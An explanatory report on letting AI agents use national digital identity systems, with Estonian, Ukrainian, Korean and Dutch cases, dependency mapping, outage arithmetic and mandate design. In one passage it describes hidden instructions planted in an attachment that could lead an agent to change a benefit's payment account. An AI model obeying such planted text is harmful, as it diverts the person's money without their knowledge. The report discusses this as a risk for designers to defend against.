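# Delegating government functions to AI agents: lessons from national digital identity failures

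## How a digital state identifies people and where AI agents fit in

A national digital identity system lets a government identify the people it deals with online. Tax offices, hospitals and benefit agencies use it to open the right record, to release personal data only to people entitled to see it, and to treat an electronic application as binding. The first of these systems appeared in the early 2000s and were designed for human users.

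Some governments now want AI agents to work through the same systems. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and operates other systems to complete a task on behalf of a person, company or agency, called its principal. The identity systems these agents would use have failed before, when credentials turned out to be weak, data centres burned, attackers got into registers, and agencies refused people services they were entitled to. Work that a government delegates to agents through these systems is exposed to the same weaknesses.

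### The parts of the system in Estonia

Estonia makes a good worked case, because nearly all residents use one system for nearly everything and its parts have separate names and owners.

The bottom layer of a digital identity system is the identifier, a number or code that shows which person or body a record is about. Estonia has used a national identification number since 1989. *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* (2025), an overview from the Estonian Information System Authority, which maintains much of the shared software, describes the number as public by design, because knowing it does not by itself give anyone access to more information about its holder. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former government chief information officer, compares the number to an address rather than a lock and notes that it appears on invoices and class lists. In the United States,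 by contrast, organisations have treated knowledge of a Social Security number as proof of identity, so a leak of the number does real damage.

The number gets its authority from a register, an official database whose entries have legal effect. Estonia's Police and Border Guard Board checks who a person is and enters the name and number in the Population Register. Every later proof of identity refers to that entry.

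A credential proves who is acting. Estonia's main credential is the ID card, which citizens living in the country must hold from the age of 15. Its chip stores secret keys that the holder unlocks with a PIN. Mobile-ID keeps the keys on a phone's SIM card. Smart-ID, a private company's product, splits them between a phone and a server and never brings the parts together.

When a cardholder logs in, the service sends a fresh random number, the holder types the PIN, and the chip uses its secret key to compute a response. Only the secret key can produce this response, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid response shows that the right card is present, but not whose card it is. A certificate, which is a statement signed by a trusted issuer, links the key to a particular person or system.

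Every Estonian credential carries two certificates, one for logging in and one for signing, each with its own keys and usually its own PIN. Logging in therefore doesn't mean a person has agreed to anything. To make a digital signature, software reduces the document to a short mathematical fingerprint, and the card uses the signing key to compute a value from it. If anyone changes the text afterwards, the signature no longer passes verification. A separate timestamping service records the time, and the law gives the result the force of a handwritten signature. The issuer can renew or revoke the two certificates only as a pair.

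Revocation permanently ends a credential before it expires, while suspension disables it temporarily. An ID card's certificates last five years and the card can be lost at any time, so a service needs to check that a certificate is still valid whenever it is used. It can send the issuer a live query about the certificate or consult a published list of revoked ones. For a long time, SK ID Solutions, a company founded by banks and telecoms firms, issued all of Estonia's certificates. Its *ESTEID2018 Certification Practice Statement* (2026) now covers only ID cards from before 15 November 2025, and the authority's overview names a second company, Zetes Estonia, as the issuer for newer ones. A service that accepts every card must be able to check certificates with both companies.

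The last part is the data-exchange layer, a shared system that lets agencies keep their own databases and query each other's. Estonia's is called X-tee. The National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer*, quoting the operator's own factsheet, reports that X-tee carried 374.9 million queries among 1,000 organisations in July 2026, or about 140 a second. The software company Nortal found that the state supplies the data in about 90% of calls. Some of the traffic exists because the law bars agencies from asking citizens for data that another agency already holds.

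Software has queried Estonian registers for a quarter of a century, mostly by following steps that its owners set in advance. An AI agent decides which steps to take, and may do so on behalf of someone outside the organisation that holds the data.

### Other national models

Other states assign the same parts to different organisations. In Sweden, private companies, mainly banks, provide digital identity, according to *Managing digital identity* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the United Kingdom's public spending watchdog. Public services there rely on a login that the state does not run. Estonia differs from Sweden in degree, since the privately owned Smart-ID accounted for more than half of the logins through Estonia's government login service in 2023.

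India's national identity system, Aadhaar, identifies people by their biometrics. Larkin and DiResta (2025), in *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust*, report that Aadhaar, which dates from 2009, historically required iris scans and all ten fingerprints and began moving to face authentication in 2021. By July 2024 the authorities had generated more than 1.38 billion Aadhaar numbers. Part of the case for biometrics is that they can distinguish people who have few paper records, and a third of the population lacked birth certificates when the programme began. But biometrics are poorly suited to delegation, because an agent has no face or fingerprint to present and a person whose biometric data leaks cannot change their fingerprints. After earlier data breaches, India also let people generate temporary tokens to use in place of their Aadhaar numbers.

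The United Kingdom has no single identifier or credential. Health, tax, pensions and driving each have their own numbers, and the health service's login is not linked to GOV.UK One Login, the government's general login. A plan for a government-issued digital identity would have added a common credential. Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) reported on 18 July that Burnham would scrap the plan when he took office two days later. One Login continues, and the Institute for Government expects the planned GOV.UK Wallet for official documents to go ahead too, and private firms to keep doing much of the identity checking.

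The British case shows that a login does not by itself identify the right records or establish authority to act for someone else. The National Audit Office distinguishes between verifying that a person is who they claim to be, matching them to the right record in one system, and linking their records across several systems. An agent that logs in correctly for a John Smith may still find him under several spellings and reference numbers. The auditors also found that British services only partly support delegated authority. The designers of GOV.UK Verify, a login scheme that closed in 2023, removed support for people acting on behalf of others, so some organisations could not adopt it.

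### Three ways for software to act

An AI agent can use a public service through a citizen's login. The citizen either logs in and lets the agent control the browser, or gives the agent the PIN. The only appeal of this approach is that it needs no new infrastructure. The service cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the citizen's, so it cannot give the agent narrower permissions. Sharing the PIN also violates the terms under which Estonians hold their credentials.

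The second route is a mandate, a machine-readable record of who may act for whom, for what, and until when. Estonians already use mandates between people. For example, an accountant files a company's taxes under the accountant's own identity, with rights the company has granted. Ilves counts at least 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, which describes a project to prepare public services for agents, distinguishes three things a service must control: what an agent may read, what it may submit or change, and when a person must confirm or sign. Permission for one should not imply permission for another. Estonia also plans a separate code under which a person's agents would act.

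Software can also act for an agency, using the agency's own access to registers. The agency is then the principal, even when a citizen typed the request. Ukraine has taken this approach for its staff as well as its citizens. Daily News' *ШІ допомагатиме адміністраторам ЦНАПів надавати послуги та підвищувати рівень знань* (2026) reported in June that the government had allowed AI on the platform that clerks use in its public service centres.

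Who is responsible for an agent's mistake depends on how the agent gets access. If an agent submits a false income figure using a citizen's login, the record shows that the citizen submitted it. If the agent acts under a mandate, the record shows both the agent and the person who authorised it. If the agent is an agency's own software, the agency is responsible for the error.

### Maria's application

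Maria, an invented parent living in Estonia, must apply for a parental benefit by midnight on the last day of the month. She gives the job to her AI agent under a mandate. The benefit, the deadline and the agent's access are also invented, but the surrounding infrastructure is mostly Estonia's own. Her application depends on six things.

1. Login. Maria logs in with her ID card to grant the mandate. The agent later logs in with a credential of its own and receives a token, a short-lived digital pass that lets software use a service. Estonian public bodies send human users through a shared login service called TARA, because national rules tell them not to build login modules themselves.

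2. Certificate-status check. The service queries the issuer to learn whether the certificate behind the login is still valid. If no answer comes, the service can fail closed, which means refusing the request, or fail open, which means accepting it unchecked.

3. Mandate register. The benefits office is the receiving service, the public service that gets a request and must decide whether to accept it. It looks up whether Maria has authorised this agent, for this benefit, on this date. Estonia's Pääsuke system does this for representation between people and businesses in the services connected to it. The rules for agents do not exist yet.

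4. Data-exchange layer. The office fetches the child's birth entry from the Population Register and Maria's earnings from the tax authority over X-tee. Since the office may not ask Maria for data that the state already holds, its form has no box in which she could supply the figures when X-tee is down.

5. Benefits register. The office's own database records the application and the time of receipt. If the deadline turns on receipt, this entry decides whether Maria met it. A message from the agent that it has applied is no substitute.

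6. AI model provider. The agent plans each step by sending text to a model, usually in the data centre of a company that has no contract with the benefits office. It needs the model before the first login and at every step after that.

All six must work during the same few minutes, so the whole chain is available less often than any one of them. If Maria applied online herself instead of through an agent, she would not need the mandate register or the model provider.

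Her agent would also behave differently from her. It can fill in a form in seconds, but it can repeat a mistake or flood a struggling service with retries just as quickly. Ilves cites an estimate that one person might run dozens of agents on a given day. At only twelve each, a million residents would add twelve million users. Agents built on the same model may also all misread a reworded question in the same way at the same time, whereas people's errors are scattered. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components thought to be independent. Language models also take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker could hide a line in an attachment, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to change the account for payment. The agent might follow the instruction without Maria ever seeing it. Finally, if the company behind the model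 has an outage, retires the model or alters it, Maria's agent can stop or change even though every government system is working. These expectations are based on how the software works, as government use of agents is too recent to provide reliable rates for any of them.

### What governments run at the end of 2026

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that gather and analyse information from agents that carry out tasks. The distinction matters for public services because a citizen can check advice before acting on it, while an agent's submission may enter a register immediately. Most of the AI systems that governments run today give advice.

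Ukraine has gone furthest beyond that. Its assistant, Diia.AI, works inside Diia, the state's portal and app for public services. GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world's first government AI agent* noted that Estonia, Singapore and the United Kingdom already had government AI assistants, but Ukraine's was new in letting users obtain an official document in the chat. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A global case study from Google* (March 2026) reported that the assistant gave guidance on more than 150 services but delivered only one, an income certificate. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* gave official figures for the same month of more than 200,000 users and just over 6,000 certificates, or about three certificates per hundred users.

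In May 2026 the assistant moved into the mobile app. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) lists three new functions: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and notices of traffic fines with a payment link. The user still makes the payment. The ministry described the product as an open beta. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* repeats a ministry figure for the app that counts people, not completed services, so we can't tell from it whether the earlier balance has shifted. In August, InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) reported a bolder plan for Diia to use register data to offer a first service without being asked, by the end of the year.

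Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini model through Google's cloud platform. A gateway removes personal data before the user's text reaches the model, so Diia's ordinary software presumably draws up the certificate. The gateway limits what the model can leak, but Diia.AI still depends on Google because it needs the model to interpret the request.

A separate Ukrainian tool, a support consultant based on ChatGPT, only answers questions. Babel's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed* reports that it handled 52% of requests without a human operator in its first month. RazomUA's *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests* later put the share at about 90%. Neither figure measures how often its answers were right.

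Albania makes larger claims with less evidence. Its government has an AI "virtual minister", Diella, and in November 2026 it presented a new system of centralised public procurement. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that Diella introduced the system in a video message. According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026), Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that everything would pass through Diella. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* describes a more modest plan, in which technology is to support every step of the process while people keep making the decisions. In the agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is the autumn of the following year. Neither official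 text describes Diella awarding a contract.

| System | Answers questions | Submits or issues | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Yes, on more than 150 services | Income and residence certificates; payment links for fines | No such role described |
| Diia support consultant, Ukraine | Yes | No | No |
| Diella, Albania | Presents government policy | Support for procurement steps announced | People decide, according to the government |
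| Aruait, Estonia | Not its purpose | Pilot planned | Pilot to establish where a person must step in |

An income certificate restates what the state already has on file. If the agent gets it wrong, the citizen can order another without losing any rights in the meantime. Maria's application, by contrast, would create a claim to money, have to meet a deadline, and go through software that the government neither built nor chose. Of the projects in the table, only Estonia's Aruait addresses that case. It began in May 2026, runs until April 2028, and has a budget of one million euros. The Estonian Information System Authority has left the detailed architecture open until analysis and testing are further along.

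## Finding what the whole system depends on

Maria's application needs six things to work during the same few minutes, but that list leaves out most of what can go wrong. Each of the six also depends on servers in a particular building, a contract with a particular company, and some form of legal permission. A fire, a sale or a government order can take any of these away even when the software works.

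### Following one transaction

To find these dependencies, a designer can follow a single transaction from start to finish. System logs are a better guide than design diagrams, which tend to omit whatever engineers added later. For each component that the transaction touches, the designer records who supplies it, which building it runs in, what law, licence or contract allows it to run, and what else it depends on, including power, cooling and the people who hold the administrator passwords.

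The designer then takes each building, supplier and permission and asks what else would stop without it. Components that look separate on a diagram may share a room, a subcontractor or a licence. For Maria's application, the result might begin like this:

| What the application needs | Who provides it | What else stops with it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The state's shared service, TARA | Logins to every public service that uses TARA |
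| Certificate-status check | SK ID Solutions or Zetes Estonia, depending on the card's age | Logins and signatures with all cards from that issuer |
| Mandate register | The state | Every agent and human representative in the connected services |
| Data-exchange layer | X-tee, with software at each agency | Any service that fetches data from another agency |
| Benefits register | The benefits office | All applications for the benefit |
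| AI model | A private company, probably abroad | Every agent that uses the model, whoever its principal is |

Legal rules need their own entries in the list of dependencies. The benefits office must rely on X-tee because the law bans it from asking Maria for data the state already holds. An emergency exception to that ban would remove the dependency without new equipment.

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments keep such a list for every function the country cannot lose. The list would show each dependency, its supplier, where the supplier is based, and what the country would use instead. The paper also recommends using software to update the map of government systems from live code and traffic, because a hand-drawn map is out of date the next day. Since the map would also be valuable to an attacker, the paper recommends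 protecting it as strictly as the systems on it.

The benefits office cannot fill in the last row of the table by itself, because it may not know which model Maria's agent uses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an organisation controls a whole system when it governs every agent in it, but loses that control when agents from other organisations join. The office could still require each agent to declare its underlying model as a condition of access.

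### The Daejeon fire

The National Information Resources Service runs the data centres that host many of South Korea's government systems. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at its centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room when one of the batteries caught fire. The agency had decided to move them to the basement after a 2022 fire at a private data centre in Pangyo alerted it to the danger of keeping such batteries beside servers.

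All 709 systems in the building stopped, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), the official post-mortem by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The fire began at about 20:15, staff cut the power to the burning room at 23:02, and the rest of the building's systems shut down between 02:50 and 06:20. Firefighters fully put out the fire at 18:00 the next day.

The fire directly damaged only 96 of these systems (Lee, 2025, *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*). The other 600 or so stopped because they were in the same building. Engineers could not begin restoring any system until the evening of 28 September, after they had repaired the cooling on the lower floors and restarted the network equipment. In mid-October they were still cleaning dust out of storage equipment on the fifth floor.

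The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings in September 2026. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reported that the agency had hired two companies for the electrical work. One handed its share to the other, which brought in a third, which used two firms that were not registered for electrical work. The workers dismantled the batteries without fully cutting the power and did not properly insulate the cable ends. The auditors presume that sparks between two battery racks started the fire. A dependency map copied from the contract would have listed only the two hired companies, neither of which employed the people handling the batteries.

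An inspection might have caught the danger. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reported that the National Fire Agency had decided to inspect the centre five months before the fire, but an official at the centre refused because the server rooms were a security zone.

The government also lacked a complete list of the systems in the building. It first counted 647 stopped systems and did not correct the figure to 709 until 9 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. For almost two weeks, the people directing the recovery worked from a list missing 62 systems.

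The fire also disrupted mobile ID. Financial News' *Backup Activation Delayed Due to Budget Shortage* (2025) described a notice at the entrance to Government Complex Seoul on 28 September, telling visitors that they could not enter with mobile ID because of the fire. Their phones still worked, so the fault was presumably in servers that mobile ID relies on, whereas a guard can read a plastic card without a server.

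According to a report summarised by ksec in *Fire Destroys Government Cloud Storage System, Erasing Files for 750,000 Civil Servants*, the fire also destroyed the government's G-Drive storage system, which had no backup, and with it the individual work files of some 750,000 officials. Indonesia had discovered a similar lack of backups in 2024.

#### Why no second site took over

Asia Business Daily reported that the government had said its centres in Daejeon, Gwangju and Gongju allowed rapid switchover if one failed. But the Gongju centre had not opened. None of the agency's systems ran at two sites at once, which would have let one site carry on when the other stopped. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, using data from a member of parliament's office, reported that 4.3% of Daejeon's systems had recovery servers. None of the 96 destroyed systems had them.

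Many systems had backups, but these were only copies of the data and needed machines to run on. Staff had to restore them by hand and wait for new equipment. The cabinet approved the first 152 billion won of emergency money, most of it for computers, on 21 October, 25 days after the fire began.

At least one agency had anticipated the problem and asked in March 2024 for a recovery system for a service in the highest priority grade. The data centre agency replied in April that nobody could build one until it had settled its policy for that grade. The committee also found that no one was responsible for the risk as a whole, because the data centre agency ran the infrastructure while each ministry ran its own services.

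#### How long recovery took

By 15 October, 309 of the 709 systems (43.6%) were back, according to Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*. In the highest grade, 77.5% were back. The Daejeon centre finished restoring 693 systems on 14 November. The last 16 moved to a centre in Daegu and resumed on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

The auditors blamed part of the delay on planning. The agency's manual set no target recovery times, so staff began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. The agency had estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won. A study for the auditors, which included the cost to society, estimated it at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million.

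South Korea now plans to grade its systems partly by how many other services rely on them and whether users have an alternative. The resident register would be in the top grade, run at two sites at once, and be back within an hour of any failure. The 2026 plan sets aside 212 billion won to give 13 systems a live second site, or about 16 billion won each. Another 94 billion won, or about 0.8 billion each, would go to 121 systems whose data is copied but which staff would have to restart on other servers. Differences in the size of the systems probably explain some of the gap, but no government could pay for live copies of everything, so it needs a dependency map to decide which systems should have them.

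### Chains and fallbacks in numbers

Availability is the share of time that a component works. When a transaction needs several components at once and they fail independently, their availabilities multiply. Six components at 99.9% each give 0.999⁶, or about 99.4%. In a year of 8,760 hours, the transaction is unavailable for about 52 hours, compared with about 9 if it needed only one component.

With a fallback, we instead multiply the fractions of time that each route is down. If Maria can use either of two routes, and each is down for one thousandth of the time, both are down at once for only a millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

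That result holds only if the routes never fail for the same reason. Suppose that a tenth of each route's failures come from events that disable both, such as a fire in a building they share. Those events cause 0.1 × 0.001 × 8,760 hours of outage, or about 53 minutes a year. Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than half a minute. The expected outage is therefore about a hundred times longer than it would be if the routes shared no causes of failure. Making each route ten times more reliable would still leave about 5 minutes a year, so the designer would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

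Real fallbacks are usually chains too, and they often share a part with the normal route. Maria could apply at a counter instead of through her agent, but the clerk might query the same Population Register. The table compares these arrangements, with every component at 99.9%.

| Arrangement | Expected outage per year |
|---|---|
| One component | 9 hours |
| Chain of six | 52 hours |
| Two single-component routes, nothing shared | 32 seconds |
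| Two single-component routes, a tenth of failures shared | 53 minutes |
| Two chains of six, nothing shared | 19 minutes |
| Two chains of six with one component in common | 9 hours |

The only difference between the last two rows is that one common component. It accounts for nearly all of the 9 hours, so improving the rest of either chain would not help much.

Within a single chain, however, shared causes reduce total downtime. If the outages of all six components always coincided, the chain would be down for 9 hours a year instead of 52. Putting everything in one building can therefore reduce the average yearly downtime for Maria's application, even though the country loses every service at once when the building fails.

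The average is also a poor guide to rare disasters. At 99.9% availability, a system may be down for 8.76 hours a year, so a 95-day outage uses up 260 years of allowed downtime. A supplier that reports 99.9% after several uneventful years has no data on outages that long. For someone with a deadline, the length of an outage matters more than the yearly total. Maria's agent can try again after a ten-minute outage, but she loses the benefit if an outage begins at noon on the last day and continues past midnight.

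### A change of owner

People in the Netherlands log in to public services with DigiD, and Solvinity, an Amsterdam company, runs the hosting platform behind it. The American IT firm Kyndryl agreed to buy Solvinity for €100 million. *Solvinity calls for Dutch government to review takeover ban* (Darroch, 2026) reports that the Dutch competition regulator had already approved the deal when Willemijn Aerdts, the minister responsible for digital sovereignty, intervened because of DigiD. Aerdts blocked the sale in May 2026 on national security grounds.

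Even if the same staff had kept running the same servers after the sale, decisions in Washington could have affected a login that the Dutch state needs every day, because an American parent company must obey American court orders and export rules. A competition regulator looks at markets and prices and would not normally consider this risk.

Solvinity and its owner challenged the ban. In July a Rotterdam judge found that the government had so far acted within the law (NL Times, *Court*, 2026). Kyndryl dropped its bid in August (Gore-Langton, *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity*, 2026). The government still reviewed its decision, and upheld it on 13 October (The Hague Insider, *Dutch government upholds ban on Kyndryl takeover of DigiD supplier Solvinity*, 2026). The legal basis was the public interest under telecoms law, according to Telecompaper's *Dutch govt upholds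 veto on Solvinity sale to Kyndryl after owner's appeal*.

The ban kept an American company from taking over the platform, but DigiD still depends on a private supplier whose owner had wanted to sell. A dependency map should therefore record who ultimately owns each supplier and what law would let the government block a sale. If no such law exists, the contract can give the government the right to leave if the owner changes, and enough time and documentation to move the service elsewhere.

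### The model provider

The Dutch government could block the sale because Solvinity is a Dutch company. But a government whose citizens use agents built on a foreign model cannot block a sale of the model's provider, set its prices or overrule the provider's home government.

At the Tallinn Digital Summit in 2026, Estonia's justice minister asked what would happen if the AI that governments rely on became a hundred times more expensive, according to ComplexDiscovery. Later panels discussed a three-week shutdown that American export controls had caused that summer.

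*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, described that shutdown as it happened. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It cited national security without giving details. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

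The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the finding justified a recall and reported that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nineteen days offline.

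If Maria's deadline had been midnight on 30 June and her agent could use only Fable 5, she would have missed it by a day. The shutdown probably stopped few public services. Fable 5 had been released only three days earlier, and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most users could return to the models they had used the week before. A similar order against a model that agencies had relied on for a year would do far more damage.

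Buying access to Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft would not have helped, because access stopped there too. A second American provider would offer only partial protection. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The risk remains, since the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

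Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which blocked more harmless requests during routine programming work and passed blocked requests to an older model. An agency that had tested its agent in early June would have needed to test it again in July.

A price increase can do as much harm as an order. Suppose that agents submit a million applications a year and the model costs 20 cents per application, or €200,000 in total. If the price rises a hundredfold, the total becomes €20 million. Each application then costs €20, and a clerk who spends 15 minutes on it would probably be cheaper, but the office can switch to clerks only if it still employs some who know the work. Where citizens pay for their own agents, they also pay the increase, and those who cannot afford it need another way to apply.

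Ordinary outages matter too. If the model provider in Maria's chain is available 99.5% of the time while the other five components stay at 99.9%, the chain is down for 87 hours a year instead of 52. The model accounts for about half of that downtime.

Raieste and colleagues list four ways a country can obtain what it needs for a function it cannot lose: run it in-house, regulate a domestic supplier, share a supply with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially with rights to audit and leave. They think the software and connections around an AI model are more valuable than the model itself. If an agency owns that software and those connections, it can replace the model. But two models may respond differently to the same instructions, so a standby model is useful only if the agency has already tested it on the same tasks.

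An agency could also run a model that anyone can download. No supplier could then switch the model off or raise its price. But the agency would need its own computers, in a building with its own power, cooling and batteries. That is a reasonable trade for a function that has to keep working during a dispute with a foreign government, but the agency would take on the risk of a fire like the one in Daejeon.

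*Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence* (Teige, 2026) reported that on 6 November 2026 Nordic and Baltic ministers committed their countries to relying less on a handful of technology suppliers. Even if they succeed, alternatives will take time to build, and until then designers will have to plan around foreign models.

### Central and distributed designs

Even after Daejeon, governments have good reasons to keep systems in central data centres rather than spread them out. A small agency cannot easily staff a security team around the clock, and governments would have to patch, guard and inspect hundreds of separate server rooms. South Korea's smaller sites were not obviously safer. In June 2025, 69.5% of the facilities that housed the top two grades of public systems had no separate battery room.

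Centralisation replaces many small risks with a few large ones. A fire on one floor stopped 709 systems, and an undecided policy delayed a recovery site for a top-grade service. An earlier network outage, in November 2023, affected 189 government systems, and staff missed an equipment warning for seven hours, Asia Business Daily reported.

Estonian agencies keep separate databases, so a fire at the tax authority would leave the Population Register running. This greatly benefits the country, but Maria's application needs several registers at once. If three registers are in one building that is available 99.9% of the time, she can't use them for 9 hours a year. If they are in three such buildings, at least one is down for 26 hours a year, although all three are almost never down together. Spreading registers out therefore makes a national shutdown much rarer but small interruptions more common.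 Reducing both requires a second copy of each register somewhere else.

A second copy can fail along with the first. South Korea's interior ministry told the committee that recovery time approaches zero when the second centre is within 50 kilometres of the first. But at that distance, the same blackout or earthquake can hit both sites. A live copy also repeats every mistaken or malicious change almost immediately, so it cannot replace older backups stored elsewhere.

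Raieste and colleagues argue that governments should defend against deliberate attackers by spending heavily on a few shared identity and signature services, with different operators and one strict standard. A weak login at every agency, they say, would give an attacker many easy ways in. They accept that a shared service becomes a more attractive target as more services rely on it. They also require that no single compromise can disable more than one layer, such as identity, signatures or registers. Their evidence is Estonia's 2017 ID-card flaw, which the country could manage because people had other ways to prove who they were. Raieste works for Nortal, which builds government systems, and several co-authors are senior officials defending a design they helped to run. But the example supports their argument, because the alternatives already existed when the card failed.

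South Korea plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030 and move systems without classified data to commercial clouds, which can spread a service over several sites. The task force that recommended this included executives from Naver Cloud, KT Cloud, NHN Cloud and Samsung SDS, companies that could win the business. Private centres can also catch fire, as one in Pangyo did in 2022, although the law has since tightened their safety rules. If most agencies choose the same cloud company, the country will again depend on one supplier, even if its services are spread over more buildings.

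AI agents can undo the advantages of a distributed design in the same way. A country may keep twenty registers in twenty buildings and accept several kinds of credential, yet find that most people's agents use one company's model. If 70% of the applications for a benefit come through that model, an outage on the last day of the month would stop 70% of applicants, even though every government system was working normally. The benefits office would see fewer applications than usual, but it wouldn't know why unless it had been recording which model each agent used.

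## Giving an agent limited authority instead of a citizen's login

Even when every system in Maria's chain is running, the benefits office still has to know what her agent is allowed to do. People without a good way to delegate tend to hand over their login, and whoever receives it can do everything the owner can.

### Shared logins and false links

Norwegian banks issue a login called BankID, which people use for banking, public services and signing contracts. Someone who gives a partner their BankID password and codes to pay an electricity bill also lets the partner sign for a loan in their name. Marte Eidsand Kjørven, a law professor at the University of Oslo, has led research on cases in which partners and relatives misused a BankID to borrow money. The lender sees a valid signature in the owner's name, so the owner has to show that someone else made it, and may be held responsible for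 being careless with the password. Norway's Financial Contracts Act, in force since 2023, limits how much of the loss the owner bears. It can't prevent the misuse, because a lender can't see from the login that the partner was only supposed to pay the electricity bill.

In Australia, criminals committed fraud without anyone sharing a login. An account on myGov, the federal government's portal, is of little use until its holder links it to a record at an agency such as the tax office. Criminals opened new accounts and used stolen personal details to link them to other people's tax records. They then changed the bank account for refunds and filed false claims. Strong passwords didn't protect the victims, because the criminals never used the victims' own accounts. The Australian Taxation Office put the fraud at A$557 million between July 2021 and February 2023, the broadcaster ABC reported.

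Linking an account to a record gives the account authority over that record, so linking needs enough proof to justify the most harmful action the account can then take. The same applies to mandates. If registering an agent for Maria takes only her name, her personal code and last year's income, a criminal who knows these details can register one too.

### Sorting what the agent may do

"Apply for parental benefit" is too large a task to delegate as a single unit. A designer can break it into smaller functions and classify each as viewing, preparing, submitting or signing. Ilves describes how business bank accounts in Estonia already work much like this. One user may view the account, another may prepare payments, and only a board member may approve payments above a threshold.

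For each function, the designer then asks whether anyone can undo the effect and what a day's delay would cost.

| Function | Type | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of a day's delay | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the child's birth entry | Viewing | No | Usually none | The agent, if it needs the entry |
| Fill in the form | Preparing | Yes | Usually none | The agent |
| File the application | Submitting | Yes, Maria can withdraw it | The whole benefit, on the last day | The agent, with a notice to Maria |
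| Change the account for payment | Submitting | Only until the money leaves | A late payment at worst | Maria |
| Declare that the facts are true | Signing | No | None, if the office accepts a later signature | Maria |

Letting an agent view records is riskier than it looks, because nobody can make a leaked medical record private again, while an office can usually cancel a mistaken application.

The agent can file just before a deadline, at 23:50 while Maria is asleep, but only Maria should declare that the facts are true. The office could resolve this by accepting the agent's filing provisionally. The filing would fix the date of receipt, and Maria would have 14 days to sign before it lapsed. The urgent step would then be easy to undo, but the office would have to store and clear out some unsigned applications.

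Maria's confirmation protects her only if requests for it are rare. If she had to confirm everything, a dozen agents that each ask five questions a day would send her 60 requests daily, and she would soon approve them without reading.

Spending limits need similar care. Estonia's economy minister, Liina Vahtras, has suggested that a person might let an agent pay bills of up to €100 and confirm larger ones personally. That caps each payment but not the total. An agent that made one €100 payment a minute could spend €144,000 in a day, if the account held that much. A safer rule would allow up to €100 per bill and €300 per month, payable only to companies that already send Maria bills. She could then lose at most €300 a month, and she would know which companies had received it.

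### A mandate for Maria's agent

Pääsuke, Estonia's system for managing mandates, covers both authority that people grant and authority that comes directly from law, such as a parent's. A legal opinion on the system from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA, 2026) distinguishes users, who manage the mandates they have given and received, from an organisation that lets users rely on those mandates in its service.

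An agent needs a tighter mandate than an accountant. An accountant with broad access to a company's taxes has a reputation and a livelihood to lose by abusing it. Software has neither, so the written limits have to do more of the work. Maria's mandate might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | Maria, by her personal code |
| Agent | Her agent's code, and the public key of one particular program |
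| Receiving service | The benefits office only |
| May view | The status of this application |
| May prepare | One application for parental benefit for one named child |
| May submit | The same application, once |
| Money | No payments; the benefit goes to the account already on file |
| May sign | Nothing; Maria signs within 14 days |
| Valid | From 09:00 on 24 November to the end of 30 November 2026 |
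| Right to sub-delegate | One level, for preparing only |
| Notice | The office messages Maria directly after any submission |
| Authorised by | Maria's digital signature, with a timestamp |

The agent has no permission to see Maria's earnings or her child's birth entry. It can apply without them because the office fetches both over X-tee. Designers often give an agent the data a human applicant would need, even when the receiving service could collect it directly.

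The office should test whether the mandate was valid when the application arrived, not when its software checks the mandate. Otherwise, if the agent files at 23:59 on 30 November, just before the mandate expires, and the software checks the mandate at 00:02, the office will refuse an application that arrived on time.

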